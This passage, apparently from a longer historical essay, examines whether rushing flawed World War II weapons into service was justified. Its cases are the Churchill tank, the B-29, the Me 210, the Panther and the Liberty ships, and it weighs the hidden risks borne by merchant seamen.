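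In February 1941 a committee of ministers considered switching some of the 2-pounder plant to the 6-pounder. The official history, *From Dunkirk to Pearl Harbor*, gives the figures often quoted for this choice, that making 100 6-pounders that year would have meant losing 600 2-pounders. It does not confirm them independently, because it cites a July 1942 speech by Oliver Lyttelton, the Minister of Production. Lyttelton was defending the government against a motion of censure, but he was quoting the Ministry of Supply's own words, that even changing half the plant would "lose some 600 2-pounders this year to get only 100 6-pounders" (Hansard, 1942).

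The ministers left the existing plant alone and relied on new factories for the 6-pounder. Output in 1941 was as follows:

| Quarter of 1941 | 2-pounders | 6-pounders |
|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar | 846 | 0 |
| Apr–Jun | 1,284 | 2 |
| Jul–Sep | 2,380 | 6 |
| Oct–Dec | 4,037 | 191 |

The committee made the right choice given what it knew. At February's rate, 600 guns were about two and a half months' output, and most of the loss would have come while ministers still feared an invasion. Lyttelton argued that the 2-pounder was useful in enclosed country such as England, where crews could fire from close range.

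The choice looks weaker later in 1941, and that was the time to reconsider it. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June, Britain was in much less danger, and by October the factories were making more 2-pounders in two weeks than they had in all of May. Output rose so quickly that 600 turned out to be only 7% of the 8,547 2-pounders made that year. The six-to-one ratio also covers only the year of the changeover, and the converted plant would have gone on making 6-pounders in 1942.

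The War Office had also lost time at the start. On 10 June 1940 the Ministry of Supply asked it to approve an order for 400 6-pounders, but it did not. According to Lyttelton, the War Office first ordered the gun in September, and production began 13 or 14 months later. An order in June might have delivered the guns about three months sooner without diverting any plant from the 2-pounder.

British troops in Libya suffered from the delay. *The Churchill Mark I Infantry Tank in Service with the Canadian Army* (Tonner, 2015) reports that the 2-pounder could pierce 57 mm of armour at 457 metres. The thickest plates on the German tanks there measured up to 65 mm, so a British crew had to get closer or hit a weaker spot, while the Germans could open fire from further away. The army also used its 25-pounder field guns against tanks (Panzer-Abwehr, *The 6pdr ATG story*, 2006). Lyttelton said they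 did this well, but a field gun waiting for tanks cannot support the infantry. By 1 June 1942 the government had allocated more than 850 6-pounders to the Middle East, but the troops had only a few when that summer's fighting began. A speaker in the House of Lords complained that most British-built tanks in Libya had carried the 2-pounder (Hansard, *Conduct of the War*).

It is hard to tell how much difference the gun made. Lyttelton attributed the loss of the ground Britain had won in Libya the previous winter first to tactical mistakes, then to the Crusader tank's unsuitability for the desert, and last to the heavier German guns. As a minister answerable for weapons, he had an interest in that order, though he admitted that he found the causes difficult to rank. The 6-pounder reached the desert in time to help turn the campaign that autumn. Keeping the 2-pounder was a sound emergency measure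 that the government left in force too long.

### The tank with a printed apology

Britain had even fewer tanks than guns. Lyttelton counted 200 light tanks, armed only with machine guns, and 50 infantry tanks in the country at the time of Dunkirk. On 11 June 1940 Prime Minister Winston Churchill urged the supply committee to reject any modification that would delay tank production even slightly. The next month he said the choice was between a fairly good tank and no tank at all. This design freeze suited tanks that the factories were already making.

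The government made one large exception and ordered a new heavy tank, later named the Churchill. On 1 July it asked for at least 500 by March 1941. That left less than nine months for testing, development and tooling, about half of what engineers usually considered the minimum. The government gave the contract to the vehicle maker Vauxhall Motors, which had never built a tank. According to Tank Archives (2023), the customer's main demand was that production start in 1941, and reliability was not a factor. The government could instead have tested the new tank for longer or relied on the Matilda and the Valentine, two infantry tanks already in production.

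Vauxhall had a tank ready for testing in December 1940, 22 weeks after starting the detailed design. In May 1941, just before the army began to receive the tank, the company added a four-page leaflet to the user handbook. The leaflet listed the known defects and explained how crews and mechanics could limit them. Vauxhall wrote that the defects existed only because there had been too little time for testing.

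The leaflet let crews take more care with the tank's weak parts. A shipyard that received steel plate with a false test report would have had no such chance. Vauxhall also sent engineers to the regiments, and they reported faults back to the factory. By the autumn, 400 tanks were available and had proved very unreliable. The makers had to suspend production for a time. In November the authorities decided to rework the early tanks, and in March and April 1942 Vauxhall and another firm, Broom & Wade, began switching their production lines to this work. A Canadian brigade, one of the tank's main early users, started sending its tanks back at the end of May.

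Lyttelton defended the decision by saying that the tank of mid-1942 would run for about 750 miles without major repairs. A perfect tank of its type would run for 1,500, but insisting on the greatest possible reliability might have left Britain with only a half or a quarter as many tanks. At those rates, 400 rushed tanks could cover a combined 300,000 miles before they needed major repairs, while 200 perfect tanks could cover the same distance and 100 could cover 150,000. So if waiting would only have halved the number of tanks, rushing did not increase the total mileage. It still gave the army twice as many guns at one time, which mattered more in England, where no tank had far to go to meet an invader. The tanks of 1941 were worse than those Lyttelton described, so this comparison slightly overstates the benefit of rushing.

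More seriously, the Churchill arrived too late for the emergency. Vauxhall and its partners had delivered only 14 by 30 June 1941, a week after the German army attacked the Soviet Union. The official history concedes that the programme did not produce the heavy tank when Britain urgently needed it to repel an invasion. Factories delivered 1,035 infantry tanks in the first half of the year, but almost all were older types. If the Germans had landed that spring, the army would have had to fight them with Matildas and Valentines.

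The Churchill paid off because the army still needed heavy tanks after the danger of invasion had passed. *The Churchill Tank*, a press report from December 1942, quotes the prime minister as saying that the reduced danger had allowed a defensive tank to be turned into an offensive one. By 1943 the Churchill was sound, and it served the army well in Tunisia and later in Europe.

The official history is too generous when it says that improved versions of the Churchill tank did well in the Dieppe raid of August 1942. Tank Archives' *Prime Minister on Front Lines* (2023) records that the crews abandoned their tanks and left the Germans about 30 of them. Only one of the tank crewmen who landed returned to England. Mechanical faults had little to do with that disaster, but the raid hardly shows that the tanks did well. The official history also covers quality less fully than output. Postan explains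 in the preface to *British War Production* (1952) that security rules forced him to drop a planned chapter on the quality of weapons.

*British Tank Production, 1934-1945* (Coombs, 2011), a thesis based on government and company archives, concludes that the early design problems were unavoidable because aircraft had priority and the army needed large numbers of tanks at once. This is convincing for tanks already in production, where every change reduced output, but less so for the Churchill, which was not in production until 1941. Still, in July 1940 nobody could rule out an invasion the following spring, and the government had older tanks to fall back on if the new one failed. Rushing the Churchill was a reasonable gamble, though the benefit came in a different campaign from the one the government had in mind.

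### Ordering a bomber from a wooden model

The B-29 was a much larger risk, which people at the time called the three-billion-dollar gamble. In November 1939 General Henry Arnold, head of the US Army Air Corps, asked for permission to develop a four-engine bomber that could attack targets 2,000 miles away. On 17 May 1941 the Air Corps authorised Boeing to manufacture it, when it existed only as blueprints and a wooden mock-up. The Army already had 1,664 on order when it first flew on 21 September 1942. *The VLR Project*, a chapter of the American official history, puts the authorisation six months before the flight, but the dates it gives are 16 months apart.

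The alternative was the usual procedure, which the Air Corps had followed with the earlier B-17 when it waited six months after the first successful flight and then ordered 13. Arnold estimated that normal methods would not deliver the B-29 before 1945. He had reason to worry, because the XB-19, an experimental bomber ordered in 1936, did not fly until 1941 and never went into production.

The Air Corps had already bought two smaller bombers, the B-25 and B-26, without waiting for a prototype. The B-25 became a favourite with its pilots, but the B-26 had so many accidents that crews called it the "Widow Maker". According to *AAF Aircraft of World War II*, the Army appointed an investigating board in March 1942, suspended production, enlarged the wing and resumed production in May. The Army considered scrapping the aircraft twice more that year, but by the end of the year B-26 units were operating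 successfully in North Africa. The B-26's troubles came too late to influence the B-29 order, but they show that an air force could buy an untested aircraft and still halt production when it proved dangerous.

The Air Corps also ordered the B-32 from Consolidated as insurance against the B-29 failing. The policy was sensible, but it worked poorly. The first B-32 flew two weeks before the B-29 and crashed the following May, and repeated design changes kept the type out of combat until the last days of the war. The B-32 used the same new engine, the Wright R-3350, so it offered no protection against the B-29's most dangerous fault.

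### Why the engines burned

The B-29 needed far more power than earlier bombers, and the R-3350 provided it by packing 18 cylinders into two rings, one behind the other. The engine was cooled by air flowing past it, but that air was already hot when it reached the rear ring, and the tight covering that reduced drag also restricted the flow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The B-29’s Battle of Kansas* also reports that too little oil reached the upper cylinders, the fuel mixture was uneven, and the reduction gears tended to fail. All of these faults added heat, which sometimes started a fire. Many of the engine's parts were magnesium, a light metal that burns fiercely, so a small fire could quickly become uncontrollable.

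Extensive testing could have exposed these problems, but the programme had no time for it. On 18 February 1943 the second prototype caught fire and crashed into a factory in Seattle. The crash killed Boeing's chief test pilot, ten engineers and about 20 people on the ground. Boeing lost its most experienced B-29 staff, and changes to reduce the fire risk delayed the programme by several months.

HistoryNet reports that the United States lost 414 B-29s while bombing Japan, 147 to Japanese guns and fighters and 267 to engine fires, mechanical failures, take-off crashes and other accidents. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that engine problems alone brought down more B-29s than the Japanese did. The HistoryNet figures do not establish this, because they do not separate engine failures from other accidents.

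Haste did not cause all 267 losses. Any heavily loaded bomber making a round trip of some 3,000 miles over the sea would have had accidents. If a better-tested B-29 had suffered half as many losses, haste would account for about 130 aircraft. With 11 men in each crew, nearly 1,500 men would have been aboard those aircraft, though some of them survived.

### Fixing bombers after delivery

The Army kept changing the B-29 after production began, using combat experience to find improvements that would help crews survive. Changing the gun turret alone took weeks. If the factories had stopped for every change, they would have built far fewer aircraft. The Army therefore sent new bombers straight from the assembly line to modification centres, workshops that altered aircraft after delivery.

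The centres let the factories keep the design frozen while mechanics elsewhere fitted the changes, but the mechanics had to take apart and rebuild newly finished work. The number of aircraft delivered also became a poor guide to the number that could fight. By the Cairo conference in late November 1943, American factories had built nearly 100 B-29s, but only about 15% of them could fly.

The centres could not keep up. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they had so little hangar space that mechanics worked outdoors in all weather. The delay also affected training, according to another chapter of the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. At the end of November there was one B-29 for every 12 crews. A month later, the crews had averaged 18 hours in the aircraft and half an hour flying it in formation. They practised mainly in B-17s and the smaller B-26.

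The shortage was politically urgent because President Roosevelt wanted to encourage China to stay in the war, and Arnold had told him that B-29s would begin bombing Japan from Chinese bases on 1 March 1944. On 9 March, according to the Kansas Historical Society's *The Battle of Kansas*, Arnold visited an airfield at Salina, asked how many bombers could leave for India the next day, and was told that none could. Soldiers, civilian mechanics and teams from the manufacturers worked through the end of the Kansas winter to finish the bombers, and the first B-29 reached its base in India in early April.

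### What would a later start have cost?

The Air Corps ordered the B-29 bomber 16 months before it first flew. If it had waited for that flight and every later date had slipped by the same amount, the first B-29 raid on Japan would have come in October 1945, two months after Japan surrendered, instead of June 1944. The real delay would probably have been shorter, since Boeing could have kept refining the design, and aircraft built after more testing would have needed less modification. But even an eight-month delay would have moved the first B-29 raid on Tokyo from November 1944 to July 1945. The war might have lasted longer without the B-29, so the bombers might still have seen action, but the United States would have gone without nearly all of the B-29 campaign it actually fought.

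No other bomber could have taken the B-29's place. In October 1943 Arnold told Roosevelt that only B-29s could strike directly at Japan from China. The Army also could not have made up the time with a crash programme later. Every aircraft the American air forces used in the war was in production or under development before Pearl Harbor, because a new type rarely took less than three years to reach combat. By the standards of those who ordered it, the early start was clearly worth the extra losses.

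Those standards are open to challenge. Arnold counted starting the bombing campaign earlier as a benefit. The B-29s burned dozens of cities and killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them civilians, and two of the bombers dropped the atomic bombs. Anyone who thinks the attacks on cities were wrong, or that a blockade would have ended the war without them, will put a much lower, perhaps even negative, value on the months gained.

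The last rush in early 1944 also gained much less than the early order in 1941. *The VLR Project* calls the system for supplying the Chinese bases "fantastically uneconomic and barely workable", and the planners did not expect a decisive result from the bases. American marines landed on Saipan, in the Mariana Islands, on the day the B-29s first bombed Japan from China, and within a few months the islands became much better bases. Hurrying the bombers out of Kansas therefore gained a few months of limited bombing and some political reassurance for China, but it meant sending crews overseas with little experience of a dangerous aircraft.

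### The Me 210

The German Air Ministry also ordered an aircraft before its first flight, which took place in September 1939. It ordered 1,000 Messerschmitt Me 210s, twin-engined fighter-bombers meant to replace the Bf 110. The ministry had some reason for confidence, since Messerschmitt had already designed the Luftwaffe's main fighter, the Bf 109. It could instead have kept improving the Bf 110 until test pilots had approved the replacement.

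The pilot on the first flight complained that the Me 210 was unstable, and it proved prone to stalling and spinning. The company replaced its twin tail fins with a single large one, but this did not help enough. The factories still prepared for mass production and reduced their output of the Bf 110. After a series of accidents, the ministry stopped production in April 1942, by which time the factories had finished or partly built a few hundred.

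The Bf 110 then went back into full production. Its output had fallen in 1941 and fell again in 1942, but more than doubled in 1943, and the old design did much of Germany's night fighting for the rest of the war. Messerschmitt cured most of the Me 210's instability with a longer rear fuselage and with slats, movable strips along the front of the wings that delay a stall. The corrected design, with more powerful engines, entered service in 1943 as the Me 410.

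The Americans ordered three bombers before they had flown and got three useful aircraft, so ordering before the first flight was not always a mistake. The Germans made their worse mistake after the Me 210 first flew. For two and a half years, the ministry and the company had evidence from test pilots that it was dangerous, yet they kept preparing to build it in quantity. Ordering early could at least have saved time if the design had been good, but continuing without a fix saved none because the factories were only producing aircraft that they would have to rebuild.

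The Bf 110 kept the Me 210's failure from becoming a disaster, but it was less valuable as a fallback because its factories had already begun to switch away from it. The Luftwaffe spent much of 1942 recovering the output it had given up for the unusable Me 210.

### The Panther at Kursk

The German army developed the Panther tank in a hurry after meeting the Soviet T-34 in 1941. It chose a design in May 1942, and the first tanks left the factory in January 1943. By then the tank's weight had grown from a planned 35 tonnes to nearly 45, which strained the final drive, the gears that carry the engine's power to the tracks. Designers had also sealed the engine compartment so that the Panther could cross rivers, but this trapped heat and leaking fuel, and engines caught fire. In the spring of 1943 the army sent the early tanks back for rebuilding.

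By then Hitler was planning an attack on the Soviet positions around Kursk. In April 1943 he ordered his commanders to be ready from early May. He then postponed the attack several times, partly to wait for Panthers, and it began on 5 July. Some of his generals wanted to attack earlier. Heinz Guderian, the inspector general of armoured troops, opposed any offensive, and recalled after the war that he had warned that the Panther was not ready. The army's main alternative was the Panzer IV, an older tank whose new long-barrelled gun could destroy a T-34.

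About 200 Panthers took part. Guderian reported afterwards that by the evening of 10 July only ten were still operational at the front:

| Condition on 10 July | Panthers |
|---|---|
| Operational at the front | 10 |
| Repaired and returning to the front | 40 |
| Under repair for damage from hits and mines | 56 |
| Under repair for mechanical breakdown | 44 |
| Not yet recovered | 25 |
| Destroyed | 25 |

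Mines and gunfire did more damage to the Panthers than mechanical faults did, so the usual account, in which the tank simply broke down, is only partly right. Faults put at least 44 of the 200 out of action within six days, and fires destroyed two on the way to the battle. Many of the mines were there because the Germans had waited. The Soviet army had spent the spring laying hundreds of thousands of them and digging several lines of defence.

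Germany delayed its attack by two months, which gave the Soviets time to strengthen their defences, and still went into battle with Panthers it had not had time to fix. Even if every Panther had worked, they would have added less than a tenth to a German force of roughly 2,500 tanks and assault guns. That increase could hardly have made up for the stronger defences.

The Panther was only one reason for the delay. Hitler was also waiting for other tanks and worrying about the Mediterranean, and one of his senior field commanders thought his own forces were too weak to attack in May. The German army grew stronger during those two months, though not by enough, and an attack in May might have failed too.

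By 1944 the Panther was one of Germany's most important tanks, with a powerful gun and thick frontal armour, although its final drive remained weak. Starting production early may well have been sensible, because Germany would need better tanks for as long as the war lasted. The mistake was to delay a particular offensive to wait for the first 200 Panthers.

### What separated the successes from the failures?

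| Decision | Who made the new weapon? | What else could the forces use? | First deliveries to first major use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the 2-pounder | New factories made the 6-pounder | 25-pounder field guns | About 6 months |
| Churchill | A vehicle maker new to tanks | Matilda and Valentine | About 14 months |
| B-29 | Factories set aside for it | Nothing that could reach Japan | 11 months |
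| Me 210 | Factories that had made the Bf 110 | Bf 110 | Halted before large-scale use |
| Panther | Factories that had made older tanks | Panzer IV | Under 6 months |

The clearest difference between these cases is spare capacity. Britain made the 6-pounder in new factories and gave the Churchill to a company that was not already building tanks, so neither programme had to interrupt production of a working weapon. The United States could move work between companies, and Douglas and Lockheed took over much of the B-17 production as Boeing turned to the B-29. Germany had much less spare capacity, so switching a factory to an unproven design immediately ended its production of the old weapon, with no guarantee that the new one would succeed.

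Whether a rushed weapon succeeded did not depend on having a fallback. The B-29 succeeded although no other aircraft could have done its job, and the Me 210 failed although the Bf 110 was available. The Bf 110 limited the damage from that failure, but a fallback does not improve the new weapon, and it can even lead officials to examine that weapon less carefully.

Having time to fix a weapon helped only when people used it. The British had more than a year to improve the Churchill before it fought a major action, and Vauxhall's engineers spent that time with the regiments, finding faults. The Me 210's makers had two and a half years after its first flight and wasted most of that time. Someone also needed the authority to stop production. British and American officials stopped production of the Churchill and the B-26 within about a year of the first deliveries, early enough for the corrected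 versions to be useful.

A lasting need both strengthens and weakens the case for haste. It gave the makers of the Churchill, the B-29 and the Panther time to turn unreliable machines into good ones before the war ended. But it also makes a delay at the start less harmful, because the weapon will still be useful when it arrives. The Churchill turned out to be needed mainly in 1943 and 1944, so the British government would have lost little by testing it for another few months. Haste is easiest to justify when the need is both immediate and long-lasting, because the equipment does some good at once and the work of repairing it is not wasted.

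The B-29 and the Panther also show the danger of promising an untested weapon for a particular date. Roosevelt's commitment to China and Hitler's plan for Kursk both pressured mechanics to send out machines that were not ready. Arnold missed his date by about three months, and the Japanese could do little with the extra time, but the Soviet army used Hitler's delay to prepare its defenses.

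## Does winning the war show that the choice was right?

Britain and the United States put the Churchill tank, the B-29 and the Liberty ship into service with serious faults, and they won the war. It is tempting to treat the victory as proof that they chose well. In steps, the reasoning is:

1. The Allies accepted flawed equipment.
2. They won.
3. They needed that equipment to win.
4. So they were right to accept the flaws.

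The Allies knowingly accepted some flaws, though nobody chose brittle steel or a torpedo that ran too deep. But their need for the equipment doesn't show that they had to accept its faults. American submarines needed torpedoes, and tested ones would have served them better. Anyone defending the choice must also show that removing the faults would have done more harm than keeping them, and winning the war is not evidence of that.

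If winning the war showed that a choice was right, it would justify almost anything the winners did. EBSCO's *Battle of the Atlantic* reports that American coastal cities helped German submarines in 1942 by leaving their lights on at night. Miami did not cut its lights until midsummer, after protests in the local newspaper. The Allies won even though leaving the lights on was a mistake.

### How much did the Liberty ships matter?

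The claim that the Allies needed the equipment is most plausible for the Liberty ship. In 1944 the Truman Committee wrote that winning the war had come to depend on America's ability to build ships, and that the yards could not have built the same capacity in other types. American yards delivered 34.6 million deadweight tons of merchant shipping from the start of 1942 through May 1944, and Liberty ships made up about two-thirds of it. The Committee estimated that 1,419 of them had carried about 30 million tons of cargo by the beginning of 1944, not counting shuttle work in combat areas.

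Subtracting all those ships would exaggerate their importance, because the yards would have built something else. In November 1940, Admiral Land expected 38 of the faster freighters in the first two years for every 108 of the simple ships. By this rough estimate, the yards would have delivered about 190 fast ships in 1942 instead of 542 Liberties. Even if each fast ship did the work of one and a half Liberties, the Allies would have had about 2.7 million tons less shipping, a third of what American yards delivered that year.

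The choice of design mattered less in 1943. Once both programmes were running at full speed, the simple ship's advantage was only about 29% by Land's figures. Building the faster ship instead would have reduced that year's deliveries from 19.2 million tons to about 16 million, which would still have exceeded a full year of losses at the rate of early 1942. These estimates favour the faster ship because they don't account for the shortage of turbines, but they suggest that the Liberty's advantage was greatest in 1942.

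Besides building new ships, the Allies could keep more afloat by protecting the ones they had. In a June 1945 statement in American Merchant Marine at War's *War Shipping Administration Reports on Merchant Marine Casualties*, Land counted 204 American merchant ships sunk in the five months from March to July 1942, but only 129 in all of 1943. Although he had good reason to credit his cargo ships, he said that growing naval and air power had curbed the submarines. He added that his Commission had built 50 of the escort carriers, small aircraft carriers that accompanied convoys.

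Most historians agree with him about the submarines, according to the International Churchill Society (2024). Radar let escorts attack submarines before they reached a convoy, and from March 1943 the escort carrier *Bogue* brought aircraft to the middle of the ocean. Direction finders could also locate a submarine from a brief radio transmission, though EBSCO mistakenly attributes this to radar. Germany lost 41 submarines in May 1943, and Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded them, withdrew the rest from the North Atlantic.

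It is harder to say how much code-breaking contributed. British codebreakers could read the submarines' signals in the second half of 1941, lost that ability for most of 1942 and regained it in December. When they could read the signals, the Admiralty could steer convoys away from waiting submarines. But the Germans were reading Allied convoy signals too, and heavy losses continued for several months after the British regained access.

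Writers disagree about how close Germany came to winning in the spring of 1943. In March, 44 submarines attacked two convoys and sank more than 20 ships. Smith's *Hell's Highway* describes the supply line between North America and Britain as close to collapse. American yards were delivering nearly three Liberty ships a day and could replace those losses in about a week, so the Allies were not close to running out of ships. But the yards could not replace the cargoes or the experienced crews, and a few more months like March might have made the Allies doubt that convoys worked.

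The attacks took place in a stretch of ocean 600 to 800 miles wide that most Allied patrol aircraft could not reach. Convoys spent three or four days crossing it without air cover, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. *Did Churchill Prolong the Battle of the Atlantic?* (Bell, 2016) reports that naval historians have long complained that the Royal Air Force's Coastal Command had too few aircraft. The complaint is a serious one, because halving Allied losses in the first half of 1942 would have saved crews as well as 3.2 million tons, which is more than the Liberty's advantage over the faster ship for the whole year. It is uncertain whether more aircraft could have achieved that much in 1942.

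The Liberty ships did a great deal to carry the Allies through 1942, while escorts and aircraft defeated the submarines in 1943. Without the Liberties, a shortage of ships in 1942 would more likely have delayed the Allies' offensives than led to their defeat. Avoiding that delay was enough to justify building the ships, since a longer war would have killed many more people even if the Allies had still won.

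### Why victory is weak evidence

We can estimate how much a victory should change our minds. Suppose we think it equally likely that accepting flawed equipment raised the Allies' chance of winning from 70% to 90%, or that it lowered the chance from 90% to 80%. Because victory was likely in both cases, learning that the Allies won should raise our confidence that accepting the equipment helped from 50% to only 53%. People who judge a decision by its result usually adjust much more than this, because they forget how likely the result was anyway.

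People who judge the choice by the victory also tend to hear from the survivors. Time reported in March 1944 that Captain Walter Brunnick had sailed his Liberty ship 63,000 miles, through a hurricane and a collision, and dismissed the ships' critics with the word "Flapdoodle!" His experience was good evidence that one ship was strong, but the men who left the *John P. Gaines* in a lifeboat did not live to give their opinion of theirs. The same bias affects how people remember designs. Many more people have heard of the B-29 than of the B-32, although the Army ordered both before they flew.

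Dramatic failures can mislead in the other direction. The Liberty ship *Chief Washakie* split open off Alaska in December 1943 and cracked twice more on the way home, but reached Puget Sound under its own power. A count of the whole fleet is a better guide than either this ship or Brunnick's. *Time* found that 62 of the 1,917 Liberties delivered by February 1944 had suffered serious structural failures.

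The Allied victory does not show that haste was right, because Germany also rushed weapons into service, including the Me 210 and the Panther, and lost. A fair test would compare countries that rushed with similar countries that waited, but no two countries in the war were similar enough.

The largest difference was wealth. American yards delivered 1,896 merchant vessels in 1943, about five a day, so the eight ships lost to fractures equaled less than two days' output. By June 1943 the country had spent $552 million on expanding its shipyards, most of it government money. It could afford to finish a Liberty ship in one yard and then have another yard tear part of it out to make a troopship, for about $300,000 per ship. The Truman Committee thought much of this waste was avoidable, but it had little effect on the United States.

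A country with 50 ships and one repair yard might have the same proportion of cracked hulls and run short of food while it waited for repairs. But it would also suffer more from waiting for more reliable ships, because it would have fewer to use in the meantime. Poverty does not automatically favour waiting, because it makes both mistakes more harmful. It also makes a second design or a large repair programme harder to afford.

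### Who paid for it?

A government can gain from a risk that mostly falls on a few people. Fractures killed 26 people on welded ships of all types, while enemy action killed thousands of American merchant seamen. How many thousands depends on who is counting:

| Count | Deaths | Share of those who served |
|---|---|---|
| War Shipping Administration, to May 1945 (dead and missing) | 5,579 | 2.3% |
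| American Merchant Marine at War | 9,521 | 3.9% |

Both percentages are based on an assumed 243,000 people serving. American Merchant Marine at War's *U.S. Merchant Marine Casualties during World War II* notes that estimates range from 215,000 to 285,000. The site's larger death total, which includes men who died as prisoners or of their wounds ashore, would give merchant seamen a higher death rate than any of the American armed services. On the official count, their death rate was higher than the Army's 2.1% but lower than the Marines' 2.9%. The often-repeated claim that they had the highest rate is therefore uncertain.

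British seamen suffered far more. Hull puts their deaths at almost 32,000 out of 185,000, or about one in six. Malcolm gives 33,000 deaths in *Shipping company losses of the Second World War*. The British rate is also approximate, because *Merchant Seamen during the War* (1947), a paper in an actuarial journal, warned that the number of men at sea was always difficult to establish.

On any of these counts, cracks were a tiny part of the danger. The Liberty's speed of 11 knots, which its builders openly accepted, may have been a less visible part. According to the Seamen's Church Institute's *Merchant Marine Wartime Casualties*, Land reported that 3,200 American seamen had died or gone missing in 1942, and he blamed slow convoys, poor armament, too few escorts and inadequate safety equipment. Two years earlier he had told Roosevelt that speed mattered less than protection. If slowness caused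 even one in 200 of the American deaths, it killed more seamen than the cracks did. Many of the men who died in 1942 were on older ships and tankers, so nobody can say how many deaths the Liberty's own slowness caused.

The danger from cracks also depended heavily on which ship a seaman happened to join. By early 1944, ten of the 19 Liberty ships from a yard in Alabama had fractured, compared with eight of the 116 from one of the yards in Richmond, California. Part of the gap came from where the ships sailed, because fractures were more likely in the cold. Nearly two-thirds of the failures on welded ships happened between December and March.

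### What the crews knew

In June 1944 the U.S. Coast Guard published a long explanation of the cracks and the repairs. It said it could not have disclosed the problems in their true light earlier because experts had only just come to understand them fully. Until then, the authorities had sent instructions and pamphlets to shipyard supervisors, inspectors and surveyors. The Coast Guard mentioned nothing similar for crews, who got no equivalent of the leaflet that Vauxhall printed for users of the Churchill tank.

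Seamen had some information about the danger. The *Schenectady* had broken in two at a dock in a large city, newspapers carried stories about cracked ships, and the Truman Committee held public hearings in the spring of 1944. But Seafarers Log's *Curran's Real Role Exposed* (1944) says that censors kept out details such as where the ships had got into trouble. A seaman might therefore know that some Liberties had cracked but not whether his next voyage would be dangerous.

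Officials had a reason to keep quiet besides keeping information from the enemy. American Merchant Marine at War (2005) says that the government hid casualties partly to keep mariners at sea. The site campaigns for the seamen's recognition and may be biased toward this claim, but one piece of testimony supports it. Joseph Curran, president of the National Maritime Union, told the Committee that newspaper stories about the cracks had made it "tough" to get his members to sail on Liberties, which suggests that silence helped to fill the crews. Seafarers Log, the paper of a rival union, reported the remark to embarrass him, though he was generally defending the ships.

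Some information would have helped crews without much helping the enemy. A captain who knew which ballast arrangements put less strain on an empty ship could have protected his hull, and telling him would not have revealed a convoy's route.

### Could they refuse to sail?

Merchant seamen were civilians, and a man could decline a ship before signing on. The pay was attractive. According to the National WWII Museum's *Supplying Victory*, a seaman earned $87 to $100 a month, plus $100 a month in war zones, while an Army private earned $50. Some men badly wanted to go. Seafarers Log printed a letter from an 18-year-old who asked the union to help him get to sea after his eyesight had kept him out of the Navy, the Coast Guard and the merchant service.

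For many others, the alternative to a merchant ship was the Army. Melvin Schroeder, whom the museum quotes, recalled joining partly because a draft summons would have taken away his freedom of choice. These men still made a choice, even if both options were dangerous, and some had good reasons to prefer the sea. But agreeing to face submarines did not mean agreeing to sail in a hull that might break, especially if nobody had told them about that risk.

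After signing on, a seaman had much less freedom. Before the war, the crew of the freighter *Algic* refused to work the winches in Montevideo in support of local strikers. Time reported that the chairman of the Maritime Commission authorised the captain to put the ringleaders in irons. A record held by the U.S. Maritime Administration describes Coast Guard men boarding the *Benjamin Rush* in New York, and again in Boston, to enforce an order that kept its crew from going ashore. Although that dispute was about shore leave, a crew kept aboard by guards cannot easily leave a ship they distrust.

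Other passengers, who were prisoners of war, had no choice about sailing on Liberty ships. By mid-1944 the government had fitted out 235 of the ships to carry between 300 and 500 prisoners each.

### A good bargain can still be unfair

Adding up gains and losses treats the seamen, the soldiers and the public as if they were one person accepting a small risk for a large benefit. But a seaman who drowned when his ship broke gained nothing from the cargo that other ships delivered. Contractualist philosophers therefore ask whether each person affected could reasonably object to a policy, rather than only whether its total benefits exceed its harms. On their view, a government can choose the policy that saves the most lives and still wrong the people it endangers, for instance by hiding the danger or by sparing others at their expense.

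The two approaches lead to different judgments about troopships. Senator Wallgren and most of the shipping men who testified in New York thought that Liberties should not carry troops or serve as hospital ships, according to the New York Daily News' *Liberty Ships Praised Despite Welding Flaws* (1944). Curran agreed, except when using them that way was absolutely necessary. Seafarers Log replied that he evidently thought the ships good enough for seamen but not for soldiers.

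The Coast Guard also set stricter requirements for troopships than for cargo ships. Under a February 1944 policy, a cargo ship bound for the North Atlantic or the Gulf of Alaska in winter needed reinforced hatch corners before it sailed. A troopship on the same route also needed riveted crack arrestors along its deck. The Coast Guard planned to add four extra girders to each troopship because so many lives were at stake.

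Giving troopships priority makes sense if the aim is to save the most lives with limited repair work, since a troopship might carry several hundred men and a cargo ship only a few dozen. But a soldier usually crossed the ocean once each way, while a seaman might cross it several times a year, so on equally weak ships the seaman was more likely to experience a fracture. He could reasonably complain that the government gave him less protection because his ship carried fewer men.

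The best answer to the seamen's complaint is that delay would have put them in greater danger. If submarines sank 100 ships in a given period however many were at sea, a crew's chance of losing its ship would be one in ten in a fleet of 1,000 and one in eight in a fleet of 800. The real effect would have been smaller, because submarines find fewer targets when there are fewer ships, but even a small effect would matter. On either count of American deaths, an increase of half of one percent would have meant more additional deaths among seamen than all the fractures caused. Waiting for perfect hulls might also have kept men on older ships. Land told the Truman Committee that incomplete records showed a larger number of complete structural failures among riveted ships than among Liberties, though that comparison is weak without failure rates.

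Delay would also have endangered people who never sailed on a Liberty ship, such as soldiers waiting for ammunition. Their need is a good reason to ask seamen to take risks, but not unlimited ones, and American seamen were already dying at a higher rate than soldiers. When one group bears so much of the danger for everyone else, the others owe it whatever protection they can provide without losing the benefit of the risks it takes.

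This is a much better defense of sending the ships out than of the way the government treated the crews. Better hatch corners from the start would have caused no delay, and neither would a page of advice about ballast. A plain warning might have caused some, if enough men had then refused to sail. In that case secrecy did keep more ships sailing, but it did so by taking away the choice that made the seamen volunteers, and the government could have tried higher pay or faster repairs first.

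The government could have repaid part of what it owed merchant seamen by compensating them. When Roosevelt signed the GI Bill in June 1944, which helped veterans with education and housing, he said he trusted that Congress would soon do something similar for merchant seamen, but Congress did not. In 1988 a federal judge ruled that the Defense Department had been arbitrary in denying them veterans' status.

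## Does the same reasoning hold outside total war?

The best reason for sending merchant seamen out in flawed hulls in 1942 was that they were in danger from submarines whichever ship they joined. A government at peace is preparing for an attack that may never come. If it rushes equipment into service, it has to deal with the faults whether or not war comes, but it benefits from the early delivery only if war starts before the better version would have been ready.

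In the earlier example, waiting eight months for sound escorts would have lost the navy $80 million of protection, while accepting flawed ones would have cost it $50 million. In peacetime, the navy has to multiply the $80 million by the chance of being at war during those months. If the flawed escorts would break down as often in peace as in war, the navy should accept them only if that chance is above 62.5%. If they would break down only under the strain of war, the threshold falls to 25%. It doesn't fall to zero because the navy has to pay for the retrofit even if war never comes. Few governments at peace think war within eight months is even 25% likely.

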